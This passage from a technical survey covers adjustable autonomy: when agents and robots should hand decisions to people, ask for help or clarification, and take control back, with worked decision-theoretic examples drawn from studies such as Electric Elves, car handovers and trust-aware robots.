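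They also prove that the agent should eventually take over if, at some point, the expected cost of waiting indefinitely from then on exceeds the human's advantage. In the example with rising costs, this becomes true after 5 minutes, but the best time to take over is 15 minutes. Finding that time still requires the minute-by-minute comparison.

The chance of an answer in the next minute may also fall the longer the user stays silent. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took 5 minutes on average to answer at their workstations but an hour when Friday reached them on a handheld device. Suppose Friday sends a request to both devices and thinks the user is equally likely to be at the desk or away from it. After 10 minutes without an answer, the chance that the user is at the desk has dropped from 50% to 14%. With an advantage of 30, Friday should take the decision back after a little over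 five minutes, even though the waiting cost stays at 2 per minute.

Many of today's agents lose little by waiting for a person to answer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% of deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of 20 agents studied in depth could run asynchronously. Although these figures describe how long people will wait for an agent, they suggest that such agents often have time to wait for help. Wang and colleagues showed that an agent with other tasks can work on them while it waits.

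A hard deadline has the opposite effect, because an answer that misses it is worthless. *Late but Valuable* (2026) gives an example in which a language model's fast mode answers "reject" and its slower reasoning mode gives the better answer, "accept". The program carries out the slower answer if it arrives before the deadline, and otherwise uses a fallback. Deciding whom to ask therefore requires measuring how long each decision maker takes to answer as well as how good the answers are.

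### Buying time

Friday could also postpone a meeting. This disrupts everyone's schedule, which is itself a cost, but it lowers the cost of waiting for an answer. In the example with rising costs, suppose that one postponement would reset the cost per minute to zero. After 15 minutes, the agent could then start another wait with an expected gain of 14.5, so postponing is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If it costs 6, the best time to postpone is after about 11 minutes. By then each further minute of waiting costs more than 2, and postponing would make the next minutes less costly.

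Scerri and colleagues found that giving a person more time to answer helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. Extra time doesn't help if the person is unreachable, and it isn't needed if they are about to answer.

If every postponement carried the same penalty and returned the agent to the same state, a postponement that was worthwhile once would always be worthwhile, and the agent would keep postponing until the user responded. This could lead to something like the 50 delays, although the assistant in that case was following a learned rule that ignored the nuisance to the other participants. In the new version, the penalty depended on how many times Friday had already moved the meeting, and a fourth postponement was effectively forbidden. The planner could also favor one long delay over many short ones.

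### How a Markov decision process selects the strategy

Comparing every possible sequence by hand is impractical, and the best sequence changes when the user leaves the office. Scerri and colleagues therefore express the problem as an MDP. In the basic version, the state records who has control of the decision, whether anyone has answered, and the time. The agent can give control to someone else, take control itself, wait, or arrange more time for the decision.

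In each interval, the person either answers, which ends the problem and earns the value of their decision, or stays silent, which adds to the penalty for waiting. The system can also gain time by moving the clock back, for a fixed penalty. The best strategy is the policy with the highest expected total reward, and it specifies what to do after every possible silence.

For each interval, the published model uses the chance of an answer as estimated when the agent first asked. It should use the chance given that the person hasn't answered yet. In the example, this error makes a constant chance of an answer appear to fall, so the agent would take over after about 7 minutes instead of 15.

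The meeting version had 2,800 states for each meeting, many of them because it divided time finely. It also kept track of the user's location, which affected both how likely they were to answer and how likely they were to arrive on time. The researchers calculated the utilities of several simple strategies for comparison:

| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then take back | Ask, postpone, then take back |
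|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The user was an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting. In the large meeting, asking gained nothing if the user was away from the department. The enormous losses from waiting indefinitely come from the assumption that the cost of waiting grows exponentially. In the earlier example, where the cost grew linearly, waiting indefinitely still gained 10. The ranking of the other three strategies also changes from row to row, which is a better reason to plan for each situation than those losses are.

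When the researchers varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the policy had Friday ask in the most states at intermediate values. With a low penalty, Friday's mistakes did little harm, so it could decide alone. It also decided alone when the penalty was very high, despite being unsure, because it couldn't risk a slow answer.

Users could also overrule the planner by forbidding or requiring particular actions. Some forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Such rules resemble an autonomy profile, and the planner also avoids any earlier action that might lead to a forbidden state. Ten rules from different users removed 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28%.

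### What the deployment measured

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. Group members sent very few emails about delays because the assistants passed on the news. After the MDP replaced the learned rules, the assistants never repeated any of the four serious failures. Their remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

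This is good evidence that the new version was usable and avoided the worst errors of the old one, but weaker evidence that the strategies were optimal. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not report how much time the assistants saved or how often each decision was right. They note that users' feedback was too subjective to establish the best decision. The planner also treated every answer from a user as correct.

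The assistants changed people's behaviour as well. Some users came to meetings a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others felt they had lost privacy because Friday posted their location on a web page. The AI Incident Database lists a later article about the project, *Electric Elves* (2008), as a case of personal assistants failing to maintain social norms. The costs in the MDP covered disruption to meetings but not how users felt about being monitored.

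A simple time limit was good enough for deciding when to close the auctions for presentation slots. Delay was about equally harmful in all of these auctions, and bids arrived in a fairly consistent pattern. The researchers replaced the MDP with three lines of code that waited a set time for the human team leader and then decided. On records of three past auctions, the two versions closed bidding at similar times, with 25% and 26% of the available time left in the first auction, 14% and 20% in the second, and 29% and 23% in the third.

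To see whether longer strategies were useful elsewhere, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers. The best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. When waiting costs rose very slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to the best decision maker and leave it there, but when they rose quickly, the best strategy gave that decision maker a brief chance and then took the decision back. Every group included an agent that could answer instantly, and waiting costs always grew exponentially, so the 70% figure may not apply to settings without these features.

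### When the handover itself can fail

So far, giving someone control has meant sending a message. But a driver reading a book in a self-driving car needs time to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel, and may not manage it before the car reaches a road it can't drive on. The car is handing over control because it can't continue, so it can't fall back on its own decision either.

Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, distinguish an intended transfer of control from its result. Their control-transfer function gives the probability that each possible controller will be in control after an attempted handover. During the attempt, the current controller keeps driving. Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues make a related distinction for robots in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable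 Autonomy*. The robot's plan specifies both when to request a supervisor's attention and when to transfer control.

Wray and colleagues model the handover as a POMDP, because the car can't observe the driver's attention directly. The state includes the time left, the last message and the driver's condition, which the car estimates from noisy sensors. The car chooses which message to send next and can abort by pulling over. Its messages can start gently and become more insistent, and the plan balances the annoyance of insistent messages against the risk of running out of time.

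The planner then uses the chance of a successful handover to choose a route. Suppose one route is two minutes shorter than another but requires the driver to take over, and a failed handover adds ten minutes because the car has to pull over. Each alert has a 50% chance of getting the driver ready. If there is time for only two alerts, the handover fails 25% of the time, which adds 2.5 minutes on average, so the longer route is better. With time for four alerts, the expected delay falls to about 0.6 minutes, and the car should take the shorter route. But if the driver is on the phone and each alert has only a 20% chance of working, all four alerts fail 41% of the time, and the longer route is better again.

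A planner that assumed instant handovers would always choose the shorter route. The competence-aware system has this weakness because its transition equations leave out the time a handover takes. In a longer paper with the same title, Wray and colleagues plan the route as a stochastic shortest path problem and test the combined model on real road data from 10 cities. This data doesn't show how quickly real drivers respond.

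The model also has a safety condition. A state is "live" if whoever is in control is able to act there, and a policy is "strong" if it guarantees that the system stays in live states. A car that enters an unmapped road while still driving itself has left the live states. Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always abort a handover safely. On a road with no shoulder, the car must begin to abort early enough to stop before it passes the last safe place, so the deadline for the driver's response may come well before the end of the mapped road.

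### Answers that conflict with what the team knows

Even when an answer arrives in time, the team may not be right to follow it. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, object that earlier work on adjustable autonomy neglected this problem in time-critical settings. A person directing a disaster response may understand the overall situation better than any agent, but there may not be time to tell that person what each agent can see locally. In earlier disaster-response simulations, human advice sometimes made the team perform worse. Schurr and colleagues conclude that a team can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject human advice.

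Suppose a commander sends a fire engine down a road that another agent has just found blocked. The commander may have overlooked the agent's report, or may know that a crew is about to clear the road. Finding out which is true takes time. The utility formula for transfer-of-control strategies has no term for this delay, because it treats the decision as made when the answer arrives.

In the example with rising costs, suppose half of the answers conflict with what the agent knows, and each conflict takes 10 minutes to resolve. The resulting decision is still worth 30 more than the agent's own. For an answer that arrives after t minutes, resolving a conflict costs 2t + 10, so the average gain from an answer falls from 30 to 25 − t. The agent should take the decision back after about 8 minutes instead of 15. Resolving a conflicting answer that arrives after more than 10 minutes would cost more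 than the 30 it could gain.

A planner can represent a conflict between a person's answer and an agent's information by adding a state for "answered, but in conflict", in which the agent can accept the answer, reject it or spend time resolving the conflict. The planner then needs estimates of how often such conflicts occur and how long they last. If it used only response times, it would rate a quick but poorly informed commander as the best person to ask.

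## People who are absent, mistaken or distrustful

A commander who answers quickly may be badly informed, and the person who knows the answer may be out of the office. A planner can allow for both problems by treating people as imperfect sources of observations in a POMDP, where asking is an action and the reply, or the lack of one, is an observation that changes the system's belief.

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, did this for robots that lose track of where they are in an office building. Such a robot has no dedicated supervisor, so it asks whoever works in the office it has reached. The person can say where the robot is, but doesn't tell it what to do next. Three numbers describe the person at each location:

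- **Availability** α is the probability that they answer at all.
- **Accuracy** η is the probability that their answer is correct, if they give one.
- The **cost of asking** covers the time and interruption, and differs from person to person.

A request therefore produces a correct answer with probability αη, a wrong one with probability α(1 − η), and no answer with probability 1 − α.

Suppose a robot is 60% sure that it is at A and otherwise thinks it is at B. Someone who is 90% accurate says "A". By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in A rises to

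(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93

If they had said "B", the belief in A would have fallen to 0.14. Silence doesn't change the belief if the chance of an answer is the same in both places, because the factor 1 − α cancels out. But if the person at A answers 70% of requests and the person at B only 40%, silence is evidence for B, and the belief in A falls from 0.6 to 0.43.

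A robot can read a noisy sensor several times and average out the noise, but a person who hears the same question again will probably repeat the same answer. If the robot treated a second "A" as fresh evidence, its belief would rise to 0.99, although it had learned nothing. In the model of Rosenthal and colleagues, a robot that gets no answer stops asking and takes the best other action.

Their model applies no penalty to a request that nobody answers, on the grounds that it bothered nobody. This makes the robot more likely to ask people who are rarely in. The model also leaves out the time the robot spends waiting at the door, and the annoyance that people may feel when they notice a request but choose not to answer.

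### Learning who answers, and how well

A robot usually doesn't know these probabilities when it starts work. Rosenthal and colleagues' algorithm, LM-HOP, learns availability and accuracy while the robot does its job. In each run, it goes through these steps:

1. The robot either follows its current plan or tries a random action.
2. If it asks and gets no answer, it lowers its estimate of availability for every place where it might be, in proportion to its belief. If it is 70% sure that it is at A, the silence counts as 0.7 of a failed request there and 0.3 of one at B.
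3. If it gets an answer, it raises the availability estimates in the same proportions. It also raises the accuracy estimate for the place named in the answer and lowers the others, again in proportion to its belief.
4. It makes a new plan only if the responses differ significantly from what the old estimates predicted.

The last step uses a chi-squared test. If the robot's plan assumes that someone will answer 70% of requests, the expected number of answers to 20 requests is 14. The robot keeps the plan if it gets 10 to 18 answers, and otherwise plans again.

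Because the robot has no independent source of the truth, it judges each answer against its own belief. If it is confident but wrong about where it is, it will mark a correct answer as wrong. Silences can also distort its estimates of how often people are available. Suppose the person at A always answers correctly, the person at B never answers, and the robot always thinks the two places equally likely. Out of 100 requests, 50 at each place, it gets 50 answers and 50 silences. If it learns from the answers that it was at A and splits the silences evenly, it estimates A's availability at 50/75, or 67%, instead of 100%. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may not converge to the true values for this reason. The robot could use its new estimates to reassign the silences, which would attribute more of them to B, and repeat this until the estimates settled.

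The algorithm was tested on a small simulated problem with two offices. The robot chooses between two routes, each of which leads to its own office 75% of the time and to the other office 25% of the time. The robot can't tell which office it has reached, and the right exit depends on the office. The right exit adds 10 to its reward, the wrong one subtracts 10, and an answer from a person subtracts 1. When the two people were actually available 70% and 40% of the time, the algorithm estimated 67% and 41%. It settled within 1,000 to 2,000 runs and replanned 20 to 30 times, or 30 to 40 times when it also had to learn how accurate the answers were. Earlier methods had to replan between a thousand and a million times on problems of similar size.

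The rewards are less impressive:

| Method | Average reward per run |
|---|---|
| Always exploring | −0.215 |
| LM-HOP | 3.021 |
| Always following the current plan | 4.742 |
| Planning with the true probabilities | 5.577 |

On average, Rosenthal and colleagues' algorithm earned less than simply following the current plan, although they conclude that it earns more than either alternative. They prefer it because the simpler method did very badly when it happened to choose the route with the less available person first. But a robot that never asked anyone would earn 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, or somewhat less if later rewards are discounted. The algorithm may have lost more reward by exploring than it gained from what it learned. As printed, it takes a random action with probability 1 − 1/t in run t, so it explores more as it learns more. This is the reverse of the usual schedule and may be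 a misprint.

The same problem shows that the most available person isn't always the best one to head for. If nobody answers, the robot assumes that it reached the more likely office, so it takes the wrong exit only if it is in the less likely one. If it heads for the person with 70% availability, only the other person can correct that mistake, and they are unavailable 60% of the time, so the robot goes wrong 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% of the time. Heading for the person with 40% availability cuts this to 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5%, because the other person is more likely to answer when the robot's assumption is wrong.

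Rosenthal and colleagues also planned a route through part of a real building with 37 offices, using availability data from a study of its occupants. The planned route was longer than the shortest one but passed more people who were likely to be in. They expected more deliveries to succeed as a result, but they compared the routes only on a map.

### Advisers whose reliability changes

A person's accuracy can change during a task, for instance as they tire. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) makes the adviser's reliability part of the hidden state and lets it drift. The adviser recommends an action, and a more reliable adviser is more likely to recommend a good one. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with reliability 0 recommends each a third of the time. With reliability 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and with reliability 5 the adviser almost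 always recommends the best action. The system keeps a joint belief about the world and the adviser's reliability, and can request advice at a cost.

Advice can change both parts of that belief. Suppose a person is equally likely to be reliable (90% accurate) or to be guessing between A and B. If a robot is 60% sure of A and the person says "A", its estimate that the person is reliable rises only from 50% to 54%. If it is 99% sure of A and the person says "B", the estimate falls from 50% to 18%. Questions the system can already answer with near certainty are therefore a good test of the person, though they help little with the task.

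Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on Tag, a simulated chase across a grid. Rewards closer to zero are better:

| System | Requests per chase, random adviser | Reward | Requests per chase, good adviser | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | −10.8 | 0 | −10.8 |
| Assumes a good adviser | 21.6 | −15.0 | 3.5 | −7.3 |
| Learns reliability, assumes it is fixed | 0.33 | −11.3 | 3.2 | −7.4 |
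| Learns reliability, assumes it may change | 5.8 | −12.6 | 3.0 | −7.4 |

Learning how reliable an adviser is protects the system from a useless one and barely reduces its performance with a good one. Expecting people to improve has a drawback, because the system keeps checking on an adviser who never does. But when the adviser's quality did change partway through, that system recovered faster than the one that assumed fixed reliability.

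In another simulated task, where each request carried a penalty of 1, neither learning system ever asked for help, even when the adviser was excellent. With that adviser, a system that assumed the adviser was good scored 11.8 per trial, compared with 10.2 for one that never asked. Asmar and Kochenderfer consider the learning systems' behavior rational given their initial beliefs. But a system that never asks can't learn that its initial belief was too pessimistic, which is the same problem as with the car that stays under manual control.

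### Helpful people and busy people

Rosenthal and colleagues define availability as a fixed property of each person. But someone who ignores a robot may be unwilling to help, or may just be late for a meeting, and the robot should ask again later only in the second case. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, separated these causes with an online study. The 140 participants each played an IT administrator doing maintenance jobs around a virtual office, where a lost mail robot sometimes asked to be led to a room. The researchers varied how much spare time people had and how often the robot asked.

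Participants led the robot to the right room in 29% of cases, clicked "Can't Help" in 21% and ignored it in 45%. In the remaining 4%, they led it to the wrong place or agreed by mistake. The fitted model gives the probability of help as

**P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))**, where f = d − 0.05 − 5.9b − 8.6bq

Here d is the person's disposition, which the robot can't observe. It averages zero across people and has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Busyness b is the shortest time in which the person could reach their next job, divided by the time available, so it is 0 during a break. The last quantity, q, is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. These are some of the model's predictions:

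| Situation | Less helpful person | Typical person | More helpful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a break | 8% | 49% | 92% |
| Fairly busy, asked one time in five | 3% | 24% | 78% |
| Fairly busy, asked every time | 1% | 11% | 58% |
| Very busy, asked one time in five | 1% | 7% | 46% |
| Very busy, asked every time | Under 1% | 1% | 8% |

The less helpful and more helpful people are each one standard deviation from the typical person. Frequent requests put off people who are busy but have no effect during a break, because request frequency (q) appears only multiplied by busyness (b).

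The full model correctly predicted responses 78% of the time for people who were not in its training data. Accuracy was 70% for a version without disposition and 71% for one without circumstances. Leaving out both reduced it to 69%, about the same as always predicting a refusal.

The planner keeps a belief about each person's disposition and updates it after each request. Nanavati and colleagues slowed this update because even the full model mispredicts 22% of responses, and one refusal may be weak evidence of a person's disposition. Reaching the right room adds 1 to the robot's reward, and each request subtracts 0.2. Without help, the robot guesses among 31 rooms. If we ignore what it might learn about the person, it should ask when the probability of help is above 0.2 × 31/30, or about 21%. A typical, fairly busy person is worth asking if the robot has asked rarely, but not if it has asked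 every time.

In a second study with 100 new participants, each person met two robots, one using the full model and one using a simpler version:

| Average per session | Full model | Without disposition | Without circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.74 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Correct rooms | 4.29 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Requests | 7.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Requests that got no help | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

The full model earned about 1.5 times as much reward as either baseline. Roughly half of that advantage came from making fewer requests, and the differences in the number of correct rooms were not statistically significant. So the study supports the model mainly as a way to avoid bothering people who won't help. The robot also depended on help far more than most robots would, since it had only a 3% chance of finding a room by itself.

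A planner like this sends most of its requests to the people who are most willing to help. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could burden women disproportionately, because people tend to expect more help from them. The researchers suggest an extra penalty for asking the same person repeatedly.

Even people who are willing to help can give poor help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a robot to predict how much progress it will make with and without a person's intervention. In the user study, 20 people supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot robot exploring an outdoor site while also checking its object detections. The robot explored 678 square metres in ten minutes with the learned policy, compared with 596 with a fixed rule for detecting when it was stuck. It sent 10.7 alerts instead of 17, and 63% of them led to a helpful intervention,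 up from 47%. Participants also reported a lower workload.

The predictions account for only part of the improvement. In simulation with expert helpers, a robot that asked whenever both predictions passed fixed cutoffs explored 219 square metres, while the full policy, which also took later rewards into account, explored 232. But the simulated helpers always responded immediately, so neither policy had to learn from unanswered requests.

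### Trust as a hidden state

A robot's supervisor can also step in without being asked, and whether they do depends on how much they trust the robot. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) models trust as a hidden state that is either high or low. In the simulated task, a robot arm takes objects from grocery shelves. An object is hard to reach if an obstacle blocks the direct path. The robot succeeds alone with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones. It can attempt an object or ask the supervisor to collect it with a joystick, and the supervisor can interrupt any attempt. The team gets 3 points for a successful attempt, 1 when the robot asks, 0 for an interruption and −4 for a failure.

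The researchers fitted the model to a first experiment, in which the robot asked for help at random. They recruited 39 people and used the data from 33, each of whom completed 71 trials. Trust made little difference with easy objects. With hard ones, supervisors interrupted 6% of attempts when their estimated trust was high and 57% when it was low. The model also estimates how each event with a hard object changes trust:

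| Event | High trust becomes low | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds alone | 0% | 64% |
| The robot fails or the supervisor interrupts | 33% | 12% |
| The robot asks for help | 0% | 13% |

Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking can repair trust because it makes the robot seem cautious. But their estimate that asking restores low trust 13% of the time has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no repair. The evidence that asking does not damage high trust is firmer, with a standard error of 6 points. Even if we accept all the estimates, attempting the object restores low trust more often, about 21% of the time, because a supervisor with low trust allows 43% of attempts, 75% of those succeed, and 64% of the successes restore trust.

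From these estimates, the researchers computed a policy that never asks about easy objects and asks about hard ones unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. A one-step calculation gives almost the same threshold. An attempt that the supervisor allows is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. Because the supervisor may interrupt, an attempt is worth 1.18 at high trust and 0.54 at low trust, while asking is worth 1. The two options are equal when the probability of high trust is 0.73. The policy helps mainly by tracking trust and avoiding attempts that the supervisor would interrupt. Asking also affects later trust, but this hardly changes the threshold.

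A second experiment tested the policy on 20 new people, and the researchers used data from 18 of them. Each person worked with the trust-aware robot and with one that ignored trust and never asked. The median score was 84 with the first and 69 with the second, and people rated the first as more trustworthy. This is good evidence that tracking trust beats never asking. But the researchers estimated that, without information about trust, attempting a hard object was worth 1.02 on average and asking was worth 1, so a robot that asked about every hard object would have been an equally reasonable baseline. Comparing against that robot would have shown how much of the gain came from tracking trust and how much from asking at all.

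In a follow-up, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), Mangalindan and Srivastava gave 11 supervisors a second task and modelled their trust on a scale of roughly 0 to 10. After each trial, trust falls to 92% of its previous value and then changes by an amount that depends on the event. Asking about a hard object adds 0.52, so they conclude that asking can increase trust. But because of the 8% decline, asking raises trust only when it is below 6.5, and lowers it slightly when it is above that. Asking about an easy object adds only 0.26, so it raises trust only below 3.25.

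It is harder to tell how taking control affects trust. In both studies, the robot asked for help at random, so differences after a request are probably effects of the request. But supervisors chose when to take control, and those who did may already have been losing trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates that trust falls further after people choose manual control, though it also notes that the choice probably reflects low trust.

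### When asking changes the answer

These results are a problem for any system that learns response rates by counting, because the rates it records depend on how it behaved while recording them and can change when it acts on them.

In the model of Nanavati and colleagues, a robot that asks a typical, fairly busy person for help at one opportunity in five gets it 24% of the time. That is above the 21% threshold, so a planner that treats the rate as fixed will ask at every opportunity. The rate then falls to 11%, and the planner stops asking once its estimate reflects the drop. If the person's willingness recovers and the robot tries again, the cycle can repeat. Each estimate was right when the robot made it, but the rate changes with how often the robot asks.

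The same happens with overrides. In the first trust experiment, supervisors interrupted 18.5% of attempts at hard objects. The estimated interruption rates were 6% when trust was high and 57% when it was low, which implies that trust was high in about three quarters of those attempts. If a new policy attempts hard objects only when trust is high 95% of the time, the interruption rate falls to about 9%, even though supervisors have not become more tolerant. A planner that still used 18.5% would value such an attempt at 1.02 points instead of about 1.14.

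A robot's requests for help can change how people respond to later requests, so more data from the old policy doesn't show how they will respond to a new one. The planner can predict this only if its state includes whatever the requests change, such as how often the robot has asked recently or the system's belief about people's trust. The convergence result for competence-aware systems assumes that such effects don't occur.

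### Why competence-aware systems need a visible state

A system can manage a hidden human state when it can see everything else. In the drone example of Costen and colleagues, only the operator's fatigue is hidden, so the system can learn about it from each photo. The problem is harder when the task itself is hidden, as when a parked van blocks the robot's view. The model of Basich and colleagues can't be applied directly to that case because of the two obstacles they identified.

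The first is matching each feedback signal to a state. Suppose a driver takes over whenever a pedestrian is behind the van and never otherwise, and the car always assigns the two cases equal probability. If it divides each override evenly between the two states, it estimates an override rate of 50% in both, and no amount of data will separate them. Reassigning the signals, as with the silences earlier, doesn't help if the car starts with the same estimate for both states, because an override then doesn't favor either one. The car needs other evidence to distinguish them, such as a later camera image that shows the pedestrian.

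The timing of an override adds to the ambiguity. A driver may brake because of what they expect the car to do next, and the system would then assign the override to the wrong state and action. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* proposes extending the learning method to feedback based on what a person expects the system to do.

The other obstacle is defining competence for a belief. With the costs used earlier, acting alone costs 1 if the road is clear and 101 if a pedestrian makes failure certain. Supervision by a perfect human costs 2 on a clear road and 12 with a pedestrian, and manual control costs 11 either way. The car's competence is therefore unsupervised operation on a clear road and manual control with a pedestrian. At a 10% chance of a pedestrian, acting alone and manual control each cost 11 on average, and supervision costs 3. Supervision is therefore the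 best level for this belief, although it is not the car's competence in either state.

A planner can still find the level with the lowest expected cost for each belief, but calling that level "competence" changes the word's meaning. Cleaning a camera could change the car's competence at the crossing even if its driving and its driver stayed the same. Level-optimality would also need a new definition, because it is defined as a share of states and there are infinitely many beliefs. Basich and colleagues suggest defining competence for observations instead. But the car should use different levels for two identical images of an empty road if, in one case, it has just seen someone walk behind the van.

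The same question arises with permissions. An autonomy profile might forbid unsupervised driving when a pedestrian is near, but a car with imperfect sensors can rarely rule that out. If the rule applies whenever the probability of a nearby pedestrian is above zero, the car can almost never drive unsupervised. If it applies only above some limit, such as one in a thousand, someone has to choose the limit, and the car's compliance depends on how accurately it estimates that probability.

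## Unclear instructions and the value of a question

A system that perceives its surroundings perfectly can still be unsure what its user wants. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to book a flight to London without mentioning a budget, a departure time or whether a stopover is acceptable. The agent can guess, ask the user or, as in Wang and colleagues' model, search its records for the missing fact.

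### The intent as a hidden state

A POMDP can represent this problem if the hidden state includes the user's intent θ, meaning everything about the request that determines which result is right. As with the office robots, asking is an action, and the answer is an observation that changes the agent's belief b(θ). The reward is a measure of how well the final action fits the intent, minus the cost of the questions.

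*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) derives this POMDP from an **assistance game**, in which a user and an assistant share the same reward but only the user knows the intent it depends on. In the full game, both players choose how to behave. Once the assistant assumes a fixed model of how users answer, it has only its own choices to plan, and the game becomes a POMDP. The quality of the plan then depends on how accurate that model is.

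For agents that call software tools, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, define the intent more concretely as the exact tool call the user has in mind, including every parameter. If a user with two contacts named Alex says "call Alex from work", the agent may not need to ask which one if only one has a work number. A system that looks only at the wording would miss that the question may be unnecessary.

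### The net value of a question

Let U(θ, a) be the value of action a if the user's intent is θ. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), with the sum over all intents θ

The **net value** of a question q is the expected value of sample information, defined earlier, minus the cost c of asking:

**Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b) − c**, where b_y is the belief after answer y and the sum is over all possible answers

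Suppose a user who knows two people named Alex asks an agent to send a contract to Alex. The agent is 70% sure which one the user means. Sending the contract to the right person is worth 10, and sending it to the wrong one is worth −20. Sending it to the more likely Alex without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the agent asks and gets a perfect answer, it always gets 10, so the answer adds 9.

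Now suppose the user wants to send Alex a lunch menu, which is worth 1 if it reaches the right person and 0 if it doesn't. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 on average, and a perfect answer adds 0.3. If each question carries a penalty of 1, the net value of asking is 8 for the contract and −0.7 for the menu, so the agent should ask only about the contract.

The agent is 70% confident in both cases, so no single confidence threshold gives the right decision in both. Under the earlier single-decision rule, an agent with confidence p should ask an infallible person if p < 1 − c/L, where L is now the difference in value between the right and wrong actions. For the contract, L is 30, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 96.7% confident. For the menu, L is 1, so it should never ask.

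An answer is worth less if it might be wrong. If the user names the right Alex only 90% of the time, perhaps because they misread the question, following the answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the answer adds 6 instead of 9.

An agent's confidence can also be low when the request is clear. It may doubt that it has found the right button on a web page, for example, and the user can't help much with that. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has agents rate the uncertainty of the request separately from their confidence in the next action. A rating of 0 means that the request has exactly one correct solution, and 0.5 means that the agent would be guessing at a preference the user probably has.

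Another common approach is to choose the question with the highest **information gain**, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the intent. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) bases its method on this measure. In the example, a perfect answer removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty whether the user is sending a contract or a menu, so the two questions have the same information gain. This approach can also favour useless questions. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers may reveal a lot about them but can't help the agent choose, while asking when they need to arrive can.

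### Acting first and correcting later

Asking beforehand is unnecessary if the user can easily fix a mistake afterwards. Suppose the agent only has to put Alex's name on a draft. The right name is again worth 10, and a wrong one does no harm, but correcting it costs 3. Acting now is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 9.1

Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 9.1 for acting first, so the agent should go ahead and let the user correct it if necessary. In general, acting first is better when (1 − p) times the cost of a correction is below the cost of a question. Here that is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is below the question's cost of 1. At 60% confidence it would be 1.2, so the agent should ask.

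This assumes that the user notices every mistake. If they notice 90% and each missed mistake causes the full loss of 30, the expected loss from acting first is 0.3 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30) = 1.71, and asking is better. With these numbers, acting first is better only if the user notices almost 99% of mistakes. If a mistake can't be undone, acting first is not an option.

### How a language model estimates the parts

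To use the formula, an agent needs a list of possible intents, a probability for each, a prediction of how the user would answer, and a value for every outcome. For a request in ordinary language nobody has these, so recent methods get them from a language model. REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, handles an ambiguous question such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" as follows:

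1. The model proposes five intents, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake.
2. It scores each intent from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 and treats them as the belief.
3. The model writes five candidate questions.
4. For each question and each intent, it plays a user with that intent and writes the answer that user would give.
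5. It updates the belief after each simulated answer, drafts a response and grades it against the possible intents.
6. The program averages the grades, subtracts the cost of the messages and compares the best question with responding immediately.

Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit set by the user, and beyond that the penalty rises with length. If the user can correct a response, REVOIR adds the value of a second attempt to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely intent, so the chance would be 0.3 in the example of the two Alexes.

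Because of all this simulation, REVOIR used about 11,000 to 21,000 tokens per conversation with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2,600 for an agent that simply reasoned and then asked or answered. The extra computation is easy to justify if it saves a person's time.

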